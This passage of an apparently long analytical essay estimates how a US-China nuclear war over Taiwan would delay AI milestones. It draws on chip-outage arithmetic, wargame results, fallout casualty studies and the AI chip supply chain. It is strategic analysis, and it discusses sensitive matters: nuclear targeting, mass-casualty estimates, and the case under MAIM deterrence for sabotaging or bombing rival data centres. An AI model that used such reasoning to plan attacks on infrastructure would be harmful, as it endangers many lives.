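| 20 months | about 20 months | 5 years | 7 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 8.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 15 years | 15 years | 18.5 years | 20.5 years |

A five-year outage is enough to cause a decade's delay if the recovery is weak. The delay also depends on how far away the milestone was when the outage began. With a five-year outage, growth of 42% and a full-rate restart, a milestone that was one year away would arrive about six years late, and one that was five years away would arrive about 12.5 years late.

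These figures favour the pessimists because they count only chips and leave out improvements in algorithms. Suppose the milestone needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and algorithms were improving threefold a year before the war. If they stop improving during the five-year outage and then resume their old pace, the 8.5-year delay falls to about six years. If they never stop improving, it falls to just under three years.

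Anyone who expects the war to delay a milestone by a decade, when it had been three years away, has to explain why better software would not make up for much of the lost computing power. One reason is that researchers would have to run their experiments on a tenth of the chips they had before for five years, and many of the researchers might also be dead.

### What the argument needs to be true

The case for a delay of a decade or more combines several claims, which assume different amounts of destruction. Some would be true even if the world lost only Taiwan's industry.

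| Premise | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Taiwan stops making advanced chips | The loss of Taiwan, even in a conventional war |
| Fabs elsewhere cannot replace its output for years | The loss of Taiwan |
| Its engineers cannot pass on what they know | The loss of Taiwan, if they also die or cannot leave |
| Fabs and toolmakers outside Taiwan stop too | A general exchange, or strikes aimed at chip plants |
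| Money and power for rebuilding stay scarce for many years | Probably a general exchange |
| Chip output grows slowly after it restarts | Probably a general exchange |
| Better algorithms do not make up for the missing chips | Uncertain in any war, and likelier if many researchers die |

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that Chinese missiles could destroy the fabs without an invasion, and a nuclear exchange confined to the western Pacific would put them in even greater danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an invasion alone would cut the West off from new AI chips. This is slightly overstated now that the Arizona fab is running, though that one site cannot supply the world.

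The second premise is also fairly secure, at least for a few years, because a rival that can make the processor still needs fast memory and a way to join the two. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the suppliers of the fast memory in AI systems, and a TSMC process called CoWoS as the usual way of joining memory to processor. Two of the three memory companies are South Korean, so a theatre exchange that spread to Korea could stop production there as well as in Taiwan.

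The premise about engineers is less certain than ChinaTalk's guests suggested. In a conventional war or a small nuclear one, most of TSMC's staff might survive, and Khan himself expected some specialists to leave Taiwan and take their expertise to fabs elsewhere. An organised evacuation would help, but Yadav and Reason thought one unlikely because somebody would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance. But a nuclear strike on Hsinchu, the city around which much of the industry clusters, would kill many of the engineers as well as destroy the plants.

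The remaining fabs would stop only if the war reached the American homeland or South Korea, or if each side attacked the other's chip plants. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a scenario in which China disables American fabs, the United States retaliates against Chinese ones, and perhaps nobody is left making chips. Attacks on the United States would also hurt toolmaking in Europe, because ASML has factories in the United States and depends on a network of specialised suppliers.

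The effect of a shortage of money is harder to judge. Martin and colleagues thought that the loss of Taiwan's chips alone would probably cause a long global depression, and they noted that expensive fabs are difficult to finance in a downturn. The historical evidence on how depressions affect technology is mixed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, though people still invented a great deal in the 1930s. A government that thought chips were vital to its defence might pay for new fabs even in a depression, as long as it could still raise taxes and borrow.

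Losing only Taiwan's chip industry could cause a decade's delay if most of the engineers died, but the evidence does not suggest that this is the most likely result. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants would keep making chips, and construction estimates suggest that new capacity would fill the gap in two to five years. For the delay to last a decade, growth would also have to stay slow for years afterwards, and algorithms would have to stagnate.

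A general exchange could make every premise in the table true at once. Even 15 years might then be too short an estimate of the outage, because Schneider and Prasad assumed that the United States, Japan and South Korea could start building new fabs immediately. After hundreds of nuclear explosions, survivors might be concerned first with finding food, and the United States might be unable to build any fabs.

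## The view that government reactions would matter more than the damage

The estimates so far mostly assume that governments would want AI research to resume after the war. But they might want it far more than before, or they might forbid it. *Securitisation* is when a government starts treating something as a matter of national security and overrides the usual rules. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if this happened to AI during a war over Taiwan, governments would run secret Manhattan Projects with little room for safety research. It adds that the two sides might also sabotage each other enough to delay AGI significantly.

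A ban lengthens the delay only if it outlasts the damage. Suppose a milestone was due in m years, the chips it needs exist T years after the war, and governments ban the research for B years. Then the delay is at least

delay = (the larger of T and B) − m

Government choices matter most after a smaller war, when there is still an AI industry to direct or shut down. In the earlier example, a milestone was three years away when the war began. If the chip outage lasts 20 months and growth then returns to its old rate, the necessary chips exist 4.7 years after the war, a delay of 20 months. A ten-year ban would raise the delay to seven years. After a five-year outage and a weak recovery, the chips would take 11.5 years even without a ban, so a ten-year ban would add little.

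### Governments that race

The best evidence that war can speed up research comes from the United States in the Second World War. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which gave firms and universities more than 2,200 research contracts between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Before the war, the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture. At the wartime peak, it was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

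Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD work. Clusters with and without contracts had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970, those with the most OSRD work were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell briefly, and by 1960 was at ten times its pre-war level. Later federal money helped, but the clusters' growth did not depend on it because other companies and inventors had moved in.

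This comparison shows which counties gained, but some of their gain may have come at the expense of other American counties. Gross and Sampat also found that American patenting grew faster than foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests that the country as a whole gained. But the war had wrecked several other leading industrial countries, so part of that difference may reflect their losses.

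Military money also helped create the chip industry. The Defense Department and NASA were almost the only customers for integrated circuits in the first four years of production, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, and the Air Force paid for most of Texas Instruments' first advanced factory. NASA's Apollo guidance computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, and by 1965 the Minuteman II missile programme was an even bigger customer. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the judgement that these two programmes moved chips into large-scale production. Manufacturers learned to cut costs by filling large orders. Annual sales grew from $4 million in 1962 to $312 million in 1968, by which time private customers were buying most of the chips.

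In both cases, the government was paying for work that had little other funding. AI, by contrast, already has a great deal of private funding. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) puts the infrastructure spending of the largest American cloud companies at over $300 billion in 2025, more than 30 times what OSRD spent on contracts in all of World War II. The Defense Department now buys less than 1% of the world's chips. After a war that scared off investors, a government might have to spend heavily just to keep AI research at its old level.

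A government could also compel companies to act. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that agencies regularly use it to put their orders ahead of other customers'. The president can also use it to make companies accept contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities, though presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. That power would seem to cover taking over data-centre capacity. It is less clear whether the president could force a company to make something it does not sell, such as a model retrained without its safety restrictions. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Act would expire in December. If it had lapsed, a Congress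 that could still meet after a nuclear attack would probably revive it.

The US government has already tried to make an AI company drop its limits on military use. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the dispute ended with the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company seems unlikely to hold out like this in the weeks after a nuclear strike. The government also has stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), which describes the stakes as bids for control.

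A wartime government that took control of a laboratory might not speed up its research. It may want the surviving chips for targeting and logistics, which would leave fewer for experiments, and it may want the researchers for other work. Gross and Sampat note that the First World War disrupted research by drawing scientists out of their laboratories, whereas in the Second World War the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) mostly paid universities and companies to do the work. Secrecy can also slow research. Britain kept its wartime Colossus computers secret until the 1970s, so most later computer designers could not learn from them.

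### When the war damages the country that is racing

OSRD worked in a country whose industry the war had barely damaged. It could give MIT a radar contract and assume the university would have electricity, staff and suppliers. After a limited homeland exchange, neither the United States nor China could be sure of that. Germany, Japan and Britain after 1945 are better comparisons for the damage, although none of them faced the aftermath of a large nuclear war.

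In 1946 the Allies banned applied nuclear research in Germany, and West Germany could not start work on reactors until 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union each took well over a thousand German specialists. The US Army moved key staff of the optics company Carl Zeiss west from Jena, and the Soviets dismantled much of the remaining plant. The western company now makes the lenses for ASML's lithography machines, so in this case the staff took their know-how with them.

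American troops destroyed Japan's cyclotrons in late 1945, and the occupation stopped aircraft development until 1952. Japanese chipmakers started with imported American equipment, improved on it, and led the world in making memory chips by the early 1980s.

Britain suffered heavy bombing in the Second World War but was not occupied, and its government and universities kept working. In June 1948, while bread was still rationed, researchers in Manchester ran the first program on an electronic stored-program computer. A poor and damaged country could evidently still do outstanding research. Building an industry on that research was harder, and American companies soon dominated computing.

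All three countries recovered with help from the United States, which supplied loans, machines and a large export market. After a nuclear war with China, the United States would itself need rebuilding. That makes similar me-too growth less likely, even for a government determined to race.

### Governments that stop

AI research could slow even if the government made no decision about it. A government that had lost several cities would need to provide food, housing and working hospitals, and would probably want to rebuild its armed forces. If it rationed electricity and put water pumps and cold stores ahead of data centres, AI research would stop in many places. The Defense Production Act would be as useful for this as for an AI race, since the president could use it to send transformers and generators to the public grid.

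A deliberate ban would require people to blame AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to frontier AI development, describes one route to such a ban in its *Summary* (2026). It proposes that governments build an "off switch" that would let them monitor AI development and halt it if necessary. An AI disaster that looked like a warning of imminent catastrophe could then create broad support for a short pause. The proposal concerns disasters that people recognise as AI disasters, but many survivors of a nuclear war would blame the enemy.

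According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a disaster would produce effective restraint only if, among other things, it was sudden and shocking and people thought that AI had caused it and turned against further development. A nuclear war would be shocking enough, but it is doubtful that people would blame AI for it or turn against AI development. In its discussion of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the post argues that during a conflict the public would direct most of its anger at the foreign rival rather than at AI. It also predicts that military successes with AI would increase demand for it. The post leaves open the case of a great-power conflict over AI itself, in which the link to AI would be much easier to see.

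This argument is more convincing for the war itself than for the decades after it. Anger at an enemy may fade, and investigators may find that an AI system misread a radar signal or that fear of falling behind in AI led one side to strike first. If so, a ban could gain support years later. By then, however, governments might have built military AI programmes that they would be reluctant to give up.

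Frightened governments can agree on controls quickly. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved little before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Two months after it, the United States proposed a direct communications link with Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963 (Stanley Center, 2020). A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater followed in August. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* stresses that the negotiators had a proposal ready, because the US arms control agency had already worked out a test ban that needed no on-site inspections. NTI's *Ask the Experts* credits the shock of the crisis with several more agreements over the next decade, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

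None of these agreements stopped the superpowers from developing nuclear weapons. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the 1980s. The crisis had also ended without a nuclear strike, so both governments could still negotiate and keep their promises. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy less than a year after Hiroshima. Even after a nuclear attack, the two countries distrusted each other too much to agree. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

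A ban on AI might be easier to enforce after a very destructive war. If only a few advanced fabs survived, inspectors could watch all of them. They would have more trouble finding the chips that companies had already installed around the world.

### Countries that the war did not hit

An American or Chinese ban would not bind other countries. Bego describes the EU, Britain, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine as building stronger AI industries, helped by rising defence spending. But all of them still depend heavily on the United States and China.

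The other countries have enough chips for a serious project. They hold perhaps a fifth of the world's AI compute, a larger share than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But those chips are spread over many countries and owners, and a coalition of governments would have to agree to combine them.

Getting new chips would be much harder. American Affairs counts only three companies that mass-produce advanced logic chips: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. If Taiwan and the United States could no longer make them, most remaining production would be Samsung's in South Korea, and Samsung has reportedly had trouble with its most advanced processes. South Korea and Japan also host American bases, so even a theatre exchange might hit the countries best placed to take over. Europe has ASML and Zeiss, but ASML relies partly on its American factories.

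Europe is better placed for people and models. Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris, and some of the foreign researchers in California would presumably go home if they survived. Models with published weights would still be available there, but the strongest closed models would be available only if their owners had kept copies abroad and the local authorities could access them.

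Technological leadership has moved between countries before. In 1973, the American company Perkin-Elmer released a machine that greatly improved chip production. Japan's Nikon later copied and improved the machines of another American company, GCA, and the Dutch company ASML eventually took over Perkin-Elmer's former lithography business. But Nikon and ASML could buy or study working American technology, whereas a European successor to OpenAI might be unable to buy any new chips for years.

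After a general exchange, leadership in AI would therefore probably move, most likely to Europe or to Asian countries that had escaped the war. Researchers there could build on published methods and models, but they would advance slowly because they would have few new chips. Bego expects that if money for frontier models ran short in peacetime, attention would shift to cheaper open-source models and new uses for them. After a general exchange, AI would probably spread through the surviving economies in a similar way, while the most capable models improved little. After a theatre exchange, the United States and China would probably keep their lead unless both chose to give it up.

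### How to tell which reaction is under way

A lack of published AI research could mean either a ban or a secret race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that the work had become secret. The electricity and chips used for AI are harder to hide than the research. A government that supplies power to large data centres while its cities have blackouts is probably racing, especially if it also exempts AI researchers from other war work.

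Public anger would be another sign of how governments might react. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans feared what their rival might do next. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* describes the burst of policy and spending that followed to speed up American research. Survivors of a nuclear war will probably support more military AI if they mainly fear the other country, but a ban becomes more plausible if they mainly fear automated weapons or AI itself.

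The terms of the peace would also matter. Neither side is likely to honour a ban for long if it cannot check that the other is complying, so a truce without inspections would probably lead to a race. One side might also win clearly enough to forbid the other's research while expanding its own, as the Allies did with nuclear physics after 1945. The defeated country could then lose decades of AI research with little effect on when the world reached the next milestone.

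## How large the exchange would be and what it would hit

What survived the war would limit a government's ability to race ahead on AI or to stop its development. Estimates of how long the war would delay progress differ partly because they assume different wars, and the United States and China have enough weapons to fight any of them. How far the war escalated would depend on choices that commanders and leaders made within a few weeks, and most of the evidence about those choices comes from wargames.

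### The arsenals

China has about 620 nuclear warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). The US military has about 3,700. It keeps about 1,770 of these on missiles or at air bases, while China has perhaps 34 on missiles (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025, since updated for 2026).

China stores nearly all its other warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them. A sudden Chinese attack in peacetime is therefore unlikely, but storage would matter less in a war over Taiwan, because weeks of tension or conventional fighting would give China time to fit the warheads. China has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. More than 300 of them may already have missiles, which together could carry over 400 warheads.

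The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it also reports that production has slowed, and some of its older projections were far off. Kristensen and colleagues consider the figure feasible if China fills enough of its new silos. Zhang (2026) doubts in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China is sprinting towards parity with the United States. Based on Chinese sources, he thinks the country's leaders have always sized the force according to who they think their main adversary is. New START, the last US-Russian agreement on long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, so no treaty now limits the American arsenal either (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

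China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider doing so if defeat in Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. The United States makes no such promise. *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (Aris, August 2026) cites a report that the Pentagon was considering shorter-range nuclear weapons for regional wars.

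### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The most thorough public study of how such a war might escalate is a wargame by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and MIT. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) describes 15 runs of the game, in which China invades Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players came from the government, the armed forces, universities and think tanks, and played the American, Chinese and Japanese commanders in the region. Probability tables determined the results of conventional battles, and US Defense Department software calculated many of the nuclear effects. The designers varied whether American forces could attack the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

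The players could only recommend nuclear strikes to their national leaders. The control team played those leaders and approved every request because it wanted to see as many cases of nuclear use as possible. The players did not know it would approve them all.

A team used nuclear weapons in 10 of the 15 games. In two of those 10, China detonated them only at high altitude, for their electromagnetic pulse (EMP), and nobody used any others. In seven of the other eight, the China team used nuclear weapons first because its invasion was failing. The Chinese landings usually went well at first, but the fleet that supplied them kept losing ships, and the troops ashore began to run out of supplies between the third and fifth weeks. The China teams feared that the surrender of tens of thousands of soldiers could bring down the Communist Party, and many decided that a nuclear strike was worth the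 risk, which Cancian calls "gambling for resurrection".

In the eighth case, the US team lost so many ships and aircraft in the opening days that it wrongly thought it was losing the war, and it fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces.

| How the game ended | Games | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| General exchange | 3 | China attacked first, and the United States then hit Chinese cities or military sites inside them |
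| Ceasefire with China holding part of Taiwan | 5 | China attacked first in three games and the United States in one; the fifth had no nuclear use |
| Chinese force on Taiwan destroyed, and a return to the pre-war position | 1 | China attacked first, and the United States hit the Chinese force on the island with eight warheads |
| Chinese withdrawal (5 games) or no settlement by the end of play (1 game) | 6 | None, apart from high-altitude bursts in two games |

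The number of nuclear weapons in the first strike did not reliably predict how the war ended. In one game, a general nuclear exchange began with a single low-yield weapon used on the Taiwanese leadership's bunker in Taipei, which killed about 80,000 people. The US team kept fighting with conventional weapons, China threatened Japan, and the US team responded with nuclear attacks on Chinese cities. In another game, China's first strike used 19 nuclear weapons, and the US team accepted a ceasefire.

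American attacks on cities predicted the outcome much better. They occurred in three games, and all three ended in a general exchange that killed hundreds of millions of people. In two of those games, the US team said it was aiming at military facilities in cities, but the China teams responded to the civilian deaths by hitting American cities. The distinction between counterforce and countervalue attacks may therefore matter little to the side under attack, at least when the bases are in built-up areas.

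For AI research, it matters most whether the nuclear strikes reached the two homelands. They did not in five of the ten games with nuclear use, including the two with only high-altitude bursts, so these were theatre exchanges. Three were general exchanges. The other two are hard to classify. Neither side set out to destroy the other's cities, but the United States launched a large attack on China's nuclear forces, and China still had enough mobile missiles to strike back. Matthew Cancian, one of the games' designers, writes in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that several American cities were destroyed before the US teams gave in. One of the US attacks used more than a thousand warheads and would probably have killed at least 10 million people in China at once and several times as many later, so few people would call that war limited.

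Both Cancians warn that the frequencies in the war games are not probabilities, so the results do not mean that a war over Taiwan has a two-in-three chance of going nuclear or a one-in-five chance of becoming a general exchange. Real leaders would probably refuse some of the requests that the control team approved. Only about a quarter of the China players were experts on China, and several of those experts thought China's leaders would be appalled by nuclear strikes on Taiwan, whose people they regard as compatriots. Nobody played the Taiwanese government, which might have surrendered after the first strike. The study also covered only an invasion, and its designers thought a blockade was less likely to lead to nuclear use.

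The war game results are more useful as evidence about what makes a nuclear war escalate, though the samples are tiny here too. The only nuclear response the designers recommend, a small strike on the Chinese force in Taiwan, happened just once. It nearly failed, because the China team almost retaliated with more nuclear weapons and stopped only when the US team promised not to recognise Taiwan's independence.

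### Could the war stay small?

Two other think tanks have run exercises that focus on limited nuclear use. In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation gave 15 players a scenario set in 2030, three weeks into a war over Taiwan that China was winning. Keay and Peters (2026) report in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* that the US team held back until the fourth and last turn, when it was almost out of precision weapons and jet fuel. It then sent bombers with nuclear and conventional weapons against Chinese air bases, some of them on the mainland.

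Keay and Peters conclude that the two sides could fight a nuclear war without a large exchange between their homelands. Their exercise is weak evidence for this, because it stopped on the turn in which the first nuclear weapons went off. The Chinese players said afterwards that they would have retaliated in some way and would have considered nuclear airbursts over air bases in the continental United States. Keay and Peters themselves expect a large-scale exchange would have followed if play had continued.

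The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran two exercises in the summer of 2022, one set in 2027, with China assumed to have about 700 warheads, and one set in 2030, with more than 1,000. *Avoiding the Brink* (CNAS, 2023) reports that in one exercise China hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon after American attacks on mainland China. The players representing China were willing to consider limited nuclear use because they did not expect a nuclear response.

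In the CSIS-MIT games, by contrast, nobody attacked Guam with nuclear weapons, and conventional attacks on the mainland never led a China team to seriously consider a nuclear response. With so few games in either set, the difference may be due to who was playing. The main cause of nuclear use was more similar across the CSIS-MIT and Heritage exercises. The side that thought it was losing, whether China or the United States, usually used nuclear weapons first. A quick defeat for either side might therefore be more dangerous for the rest of the world than a stalemate.

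### How many people an exchange could kill

The standard study of casualties in a nuclear war between these two countries, *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie, 2006), is now 20 years old. It used a Defense Department computer model to simulate one attack in each direction. In the Chinese attack, 20 missiles each carried a four-megaton warhead to a large American city. In the American attack, 20 warheads hit the silos that held those missiles. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) simulated an American attack on the three silo fields China has been building in its northern deserts, with two warheads for each of 270 silos. It repeated the calculation with the weather of every day in 2021.

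| Attack | Main assumptions | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Chinese warheads of 4 megatons on 20 American cities | Explosions in the air, people indoors | 16–26 million | About 41 million |
| 20 Chinese warheads of 250 kilotons on the same cities | Explosions in the air | 3–6 million | About 12 million |
| 20 American warheads of 475 kilotons on 20 silos | Explosions at ground level, average of sheltered and unsheltered people | 3.5 million | 11.2 million |
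| 540 American warheads of 300 kilotons on 270 silos | Explosions at ground level, people sheltered | 4.6 million on average, up to 14 million | Not estimated |

The table understates the difference between the two silo studies because they make different assumptions about shelter. If everyone were indoors, the attack modeled in 2006 would kill about 0.9 million people, and the attack on the new fields would kill about five times as many. The attack on the new fields uses 27 times as many warheads, but the fields are in thinly populated country. If nobody took shelter, the average toll in China would be 18 million.

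Nearly all these deaths come from fallout, which can travel hundreds of kilometres. One of the new missile fields is about 700 kilometres west of Beijing. In the worst winds, about half of the city's 21 million people could die even if they had warning and stayed indoors. Philippe and Stepanov count only deaths from acute radiation sickness in the first weeks and leave out attacks on China's older missile bases. But warheads that explode slightly above the ground might produce only half as much fallout.

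At the time of the 2006 study, China had about 200 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Report*, and only 20 of its missiles could reach the whole continental United States. It now has far more long-range warheads, many of them on mobile launchers that are hard to find. The newer warheads have yields of several hundred kilotons instead of several megatons.

A rough calculation shows the combined effect. The area that a nuclear blast wrecks grows with about the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 400-kiloton warhead wrecks about a fifth of the area that a four-megaton warhead does:

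(0.4 / 4)^(2/3) ≈ 0.22

If 400 such warheads got through, they would wreck more than four times the area of the 20 large ones in the 2006 study, but would kill fewer than four times as many people. Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie found that adding 55 smaller warheads to the original 20 raised the number of dead and injured only from about 41 million to just over 50 million, because the first 20 had already destroyed the largest cities. China would also lose some of its missiles before launch and aim others at military bases.

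The Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which published the 2006 study together, are preparing new estimates of targets, war plans and fallout. The Federation's *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026) page described these aims in April 2026 but gave no results.

The CSIS-MIT designers estimated that if the United States struck first at the start of the war, with most Chinese warheads still in storage, China could still destroy 10 to 30 American cities. If the strike came after China had fitted and dispersed its warheads, which might take a month, China could threaten up to hundreds. No plausible American attack would therefore remove the risk to the largest American cities, where the 2006 study found most of the casualties would occur.

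### Where the AI industry is

Public estimates of AI compute usually sort it by country or owner, so any figure for the share in or near large cities would be a guess. Many older data centres are on the edges of large cities, because cloud customers want fast connections. Companies have put many of the newest and largest AI sites in small towns and open country, where they can get land and power, so the urban share of AI compute has probably been falling. China has encouraged a similar move from its crowded east coast to its inland north and west.

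AI researchers are much more concentrated. In the United States, a large share work around San Francisco Bay, and most of the rest live in a few other big metropolitan areas. Chinese researchers cluster in Beijing, Shanghai and a few other large cities in the east and south. Taiwan's chip engineers are even more concentrated, along the island's urban west coast. An attack on the 20 largest cities in each country could therefore kill many of the leading researchers while leaving many of the newest chips intact.

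The estimated delay depends little on the missing percentage, which is the share of the two countries' AI compute in or near cities. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute. If a fifth of this is in or near cities and the war destroys all of that fifth, the world loses about 16% of its chips. If chip deliveries otherwise continue as planned and compute triples each year, the formula for lost chips gives a delay of less than two months for a milestone due on the day of the war. If four-fifths is in or near cities, the world loses 66%, and the delay is between five and six months.

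In a general exchange, the outage would add years to both figures, but they would still differ by only about four months if growth later recovered. So where the data centres are matters less than where the chip plants, power supply and people are.

Distance from a city protects a data centre from blast and fire, but less from the other effects of a nuclear war. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a high-altitude burst could damage electronics and power lines across a large region. Fallout would keep staff away even if the computers were intact. Some of China's inland data centres are in the same northern regions as its new missile silos, so an attack on the silos could make those data centres unusable for a while even if no warhead was aimed at them.

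### Would anyone aim at AI sites?

Outsiders do not know whether any country targets AI sites with nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* describes nuclear targeting details as among states' most closely guarded secrets. There are reasons to doubt that AI sites are nuclear targets. A data centre is a large, fragile building that conventional missiles can wreck, as Iran showed in the Gulf, and sabotaging its power supply might be enough to disable it. A planner with a limited number of nuclear warheads would probably save them for missile silos, bases and command centres.

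An enemy would have a military reason to attack data centres if armed forces depended on them, for example if a government used its surviving AI chips to choose targets and move supplies. In a countervalue attack on industry, a planner might include data centres simply because they are among a country's most valuable assets.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, makes the best-known argument for threatening AI sites directly. It describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain sole control of a superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because such a system might let its owner disarm them. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks and bomb the data centres if these failed. Because each state would expect this, none would try to gain sole control. The paper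 also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

Critics of the proposal doubt that a rival could tell when to act. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction but not a better algorithm. A state that relied on rumours about another country's laboratory might attack a harmless project or find out about a dangerous one too late.

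In the compute-loss model behind the estimate of one to five years, sabotage also delays AI progress least in the last year before superintelligence, when the reason for it is strongest. Supporters of MAIM can reply that a state a few months behind its rival might benefit from even a short delay, and that a threat can deter even if it isn't certain to work.

The most serious objection is that an attack meant to prevent a disaster could start a nuclear war. The wargames give mixed evidence. The CSIS-MIT China teams tolerated conventional attacks on their territory, including some on their nuclear forces, because they could still retaliate against American cities. The CNAS players answered attacks on the mainland with a nuclear strike on Guam. Neither wargame included an attack on a project that its owner expected to decide the future balance of power, and a government might react more violently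 to that than to losing an air base.

AI rivalry could therefore cause the war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American laboratory was months away from a system that could find every Chinese missile, they might strike before they lost their deterrent, and American leaders could reason the same way about China. How likely this is depends on what each government believes about the other's AI, which is hard to predict. All three sets of wargames simulated wars over Taiwan. A war over AI would probably begin with attacks on data centres and laboratories, so it could do more harm to AI research than a theatre exchange of the same size over Taiwan.

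### What each size of war would leave standing

A theatre exchange would spare nearly all of the world's AI chips, but whether Taiwan's fabs survived would depend partly on luck. China teams in the CSIS-MIT games mostly aimed at Taiwanese troops outside the cities, and their nuclear strikes killed between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians. Many fab buildings might survive such strikes, but Taiwan would also have been through weeks of conventional war. The two teams that opened with an EMP set it off over Taiwan, where it could damage the power grid and the fabs' equipment.

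The effect of a limited homeland exchange on AI research would depend heavily on the targets. Nuclear airbursts over a few remote air bases, like those the Heritage players discussed, would spare most of the AI industry, but a country could lose much of its AI workforce if a few large cities were destroyed.

If the United States launched a large attack on China's nuclear forces and China retaliated against several American cities, China would suffer far more. Fallout could kill millions of people in northern and eastern China, possibly including much of Beijing's population, and the country's AI research might not recover for decades. The United States would lose several cities but keep most of its data centres, and with them more than half of the world's AI compute. It is less certain that it could power them or would want to spend money on AI. This kind of war might delay Chinese AI much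 longer than it delays the worldwide milestone.

A general exchange would destroy most large cities in both countries, and with them most of the leading AI laboratories. In the CSIS-MIT games, the immediate effects of such an exchange killed hundreds of millions of people in China, not counting deaths from radiation or from the cold and hunger that soot might cause. Many of the newest data centres are in the countryside and would probably survive, as would those in countries the war had not reached.

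## How fast chip plants, data centres and power could be restored

A rural data centre that survived the war would need electricity to run and new chips to keep research growing. Both depend on long chains of suppliers. Many countries could rebuild some parts of these chains, such as server factories, but other parts depend on a single company.

### From silicon to a finished AI chip

Chip plants need silicon wafers, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of them. Japanese firms also dominate the light-sensitive coatings used to make the most advanced chips. Chip plants need helium too, and according to Epoch AI, the United States produces about as much of it as the Persian Gulf, so a war that stopped American exports could leave Asian plants short.

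The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. RTÉ reports that they can cost $300 million each. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of 44 machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard model at about 65 machines that year. It planned to raise this by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30% increase for 2028. It still expected to fall short of demand in both years, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026).

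Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, and nearly all of that production is in Taiwan. DW credits Taiwan with nearly two-thirds of world chip output, but that figure probably covers only contract chipmaking. TSMC's first Arizona plant has been producing in volume since late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process (the number labels the technology's generation, and smaller is newer). City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports that the plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives target dates for volume production of the second half of 2027 at the second plant and the end of the decade at the third.

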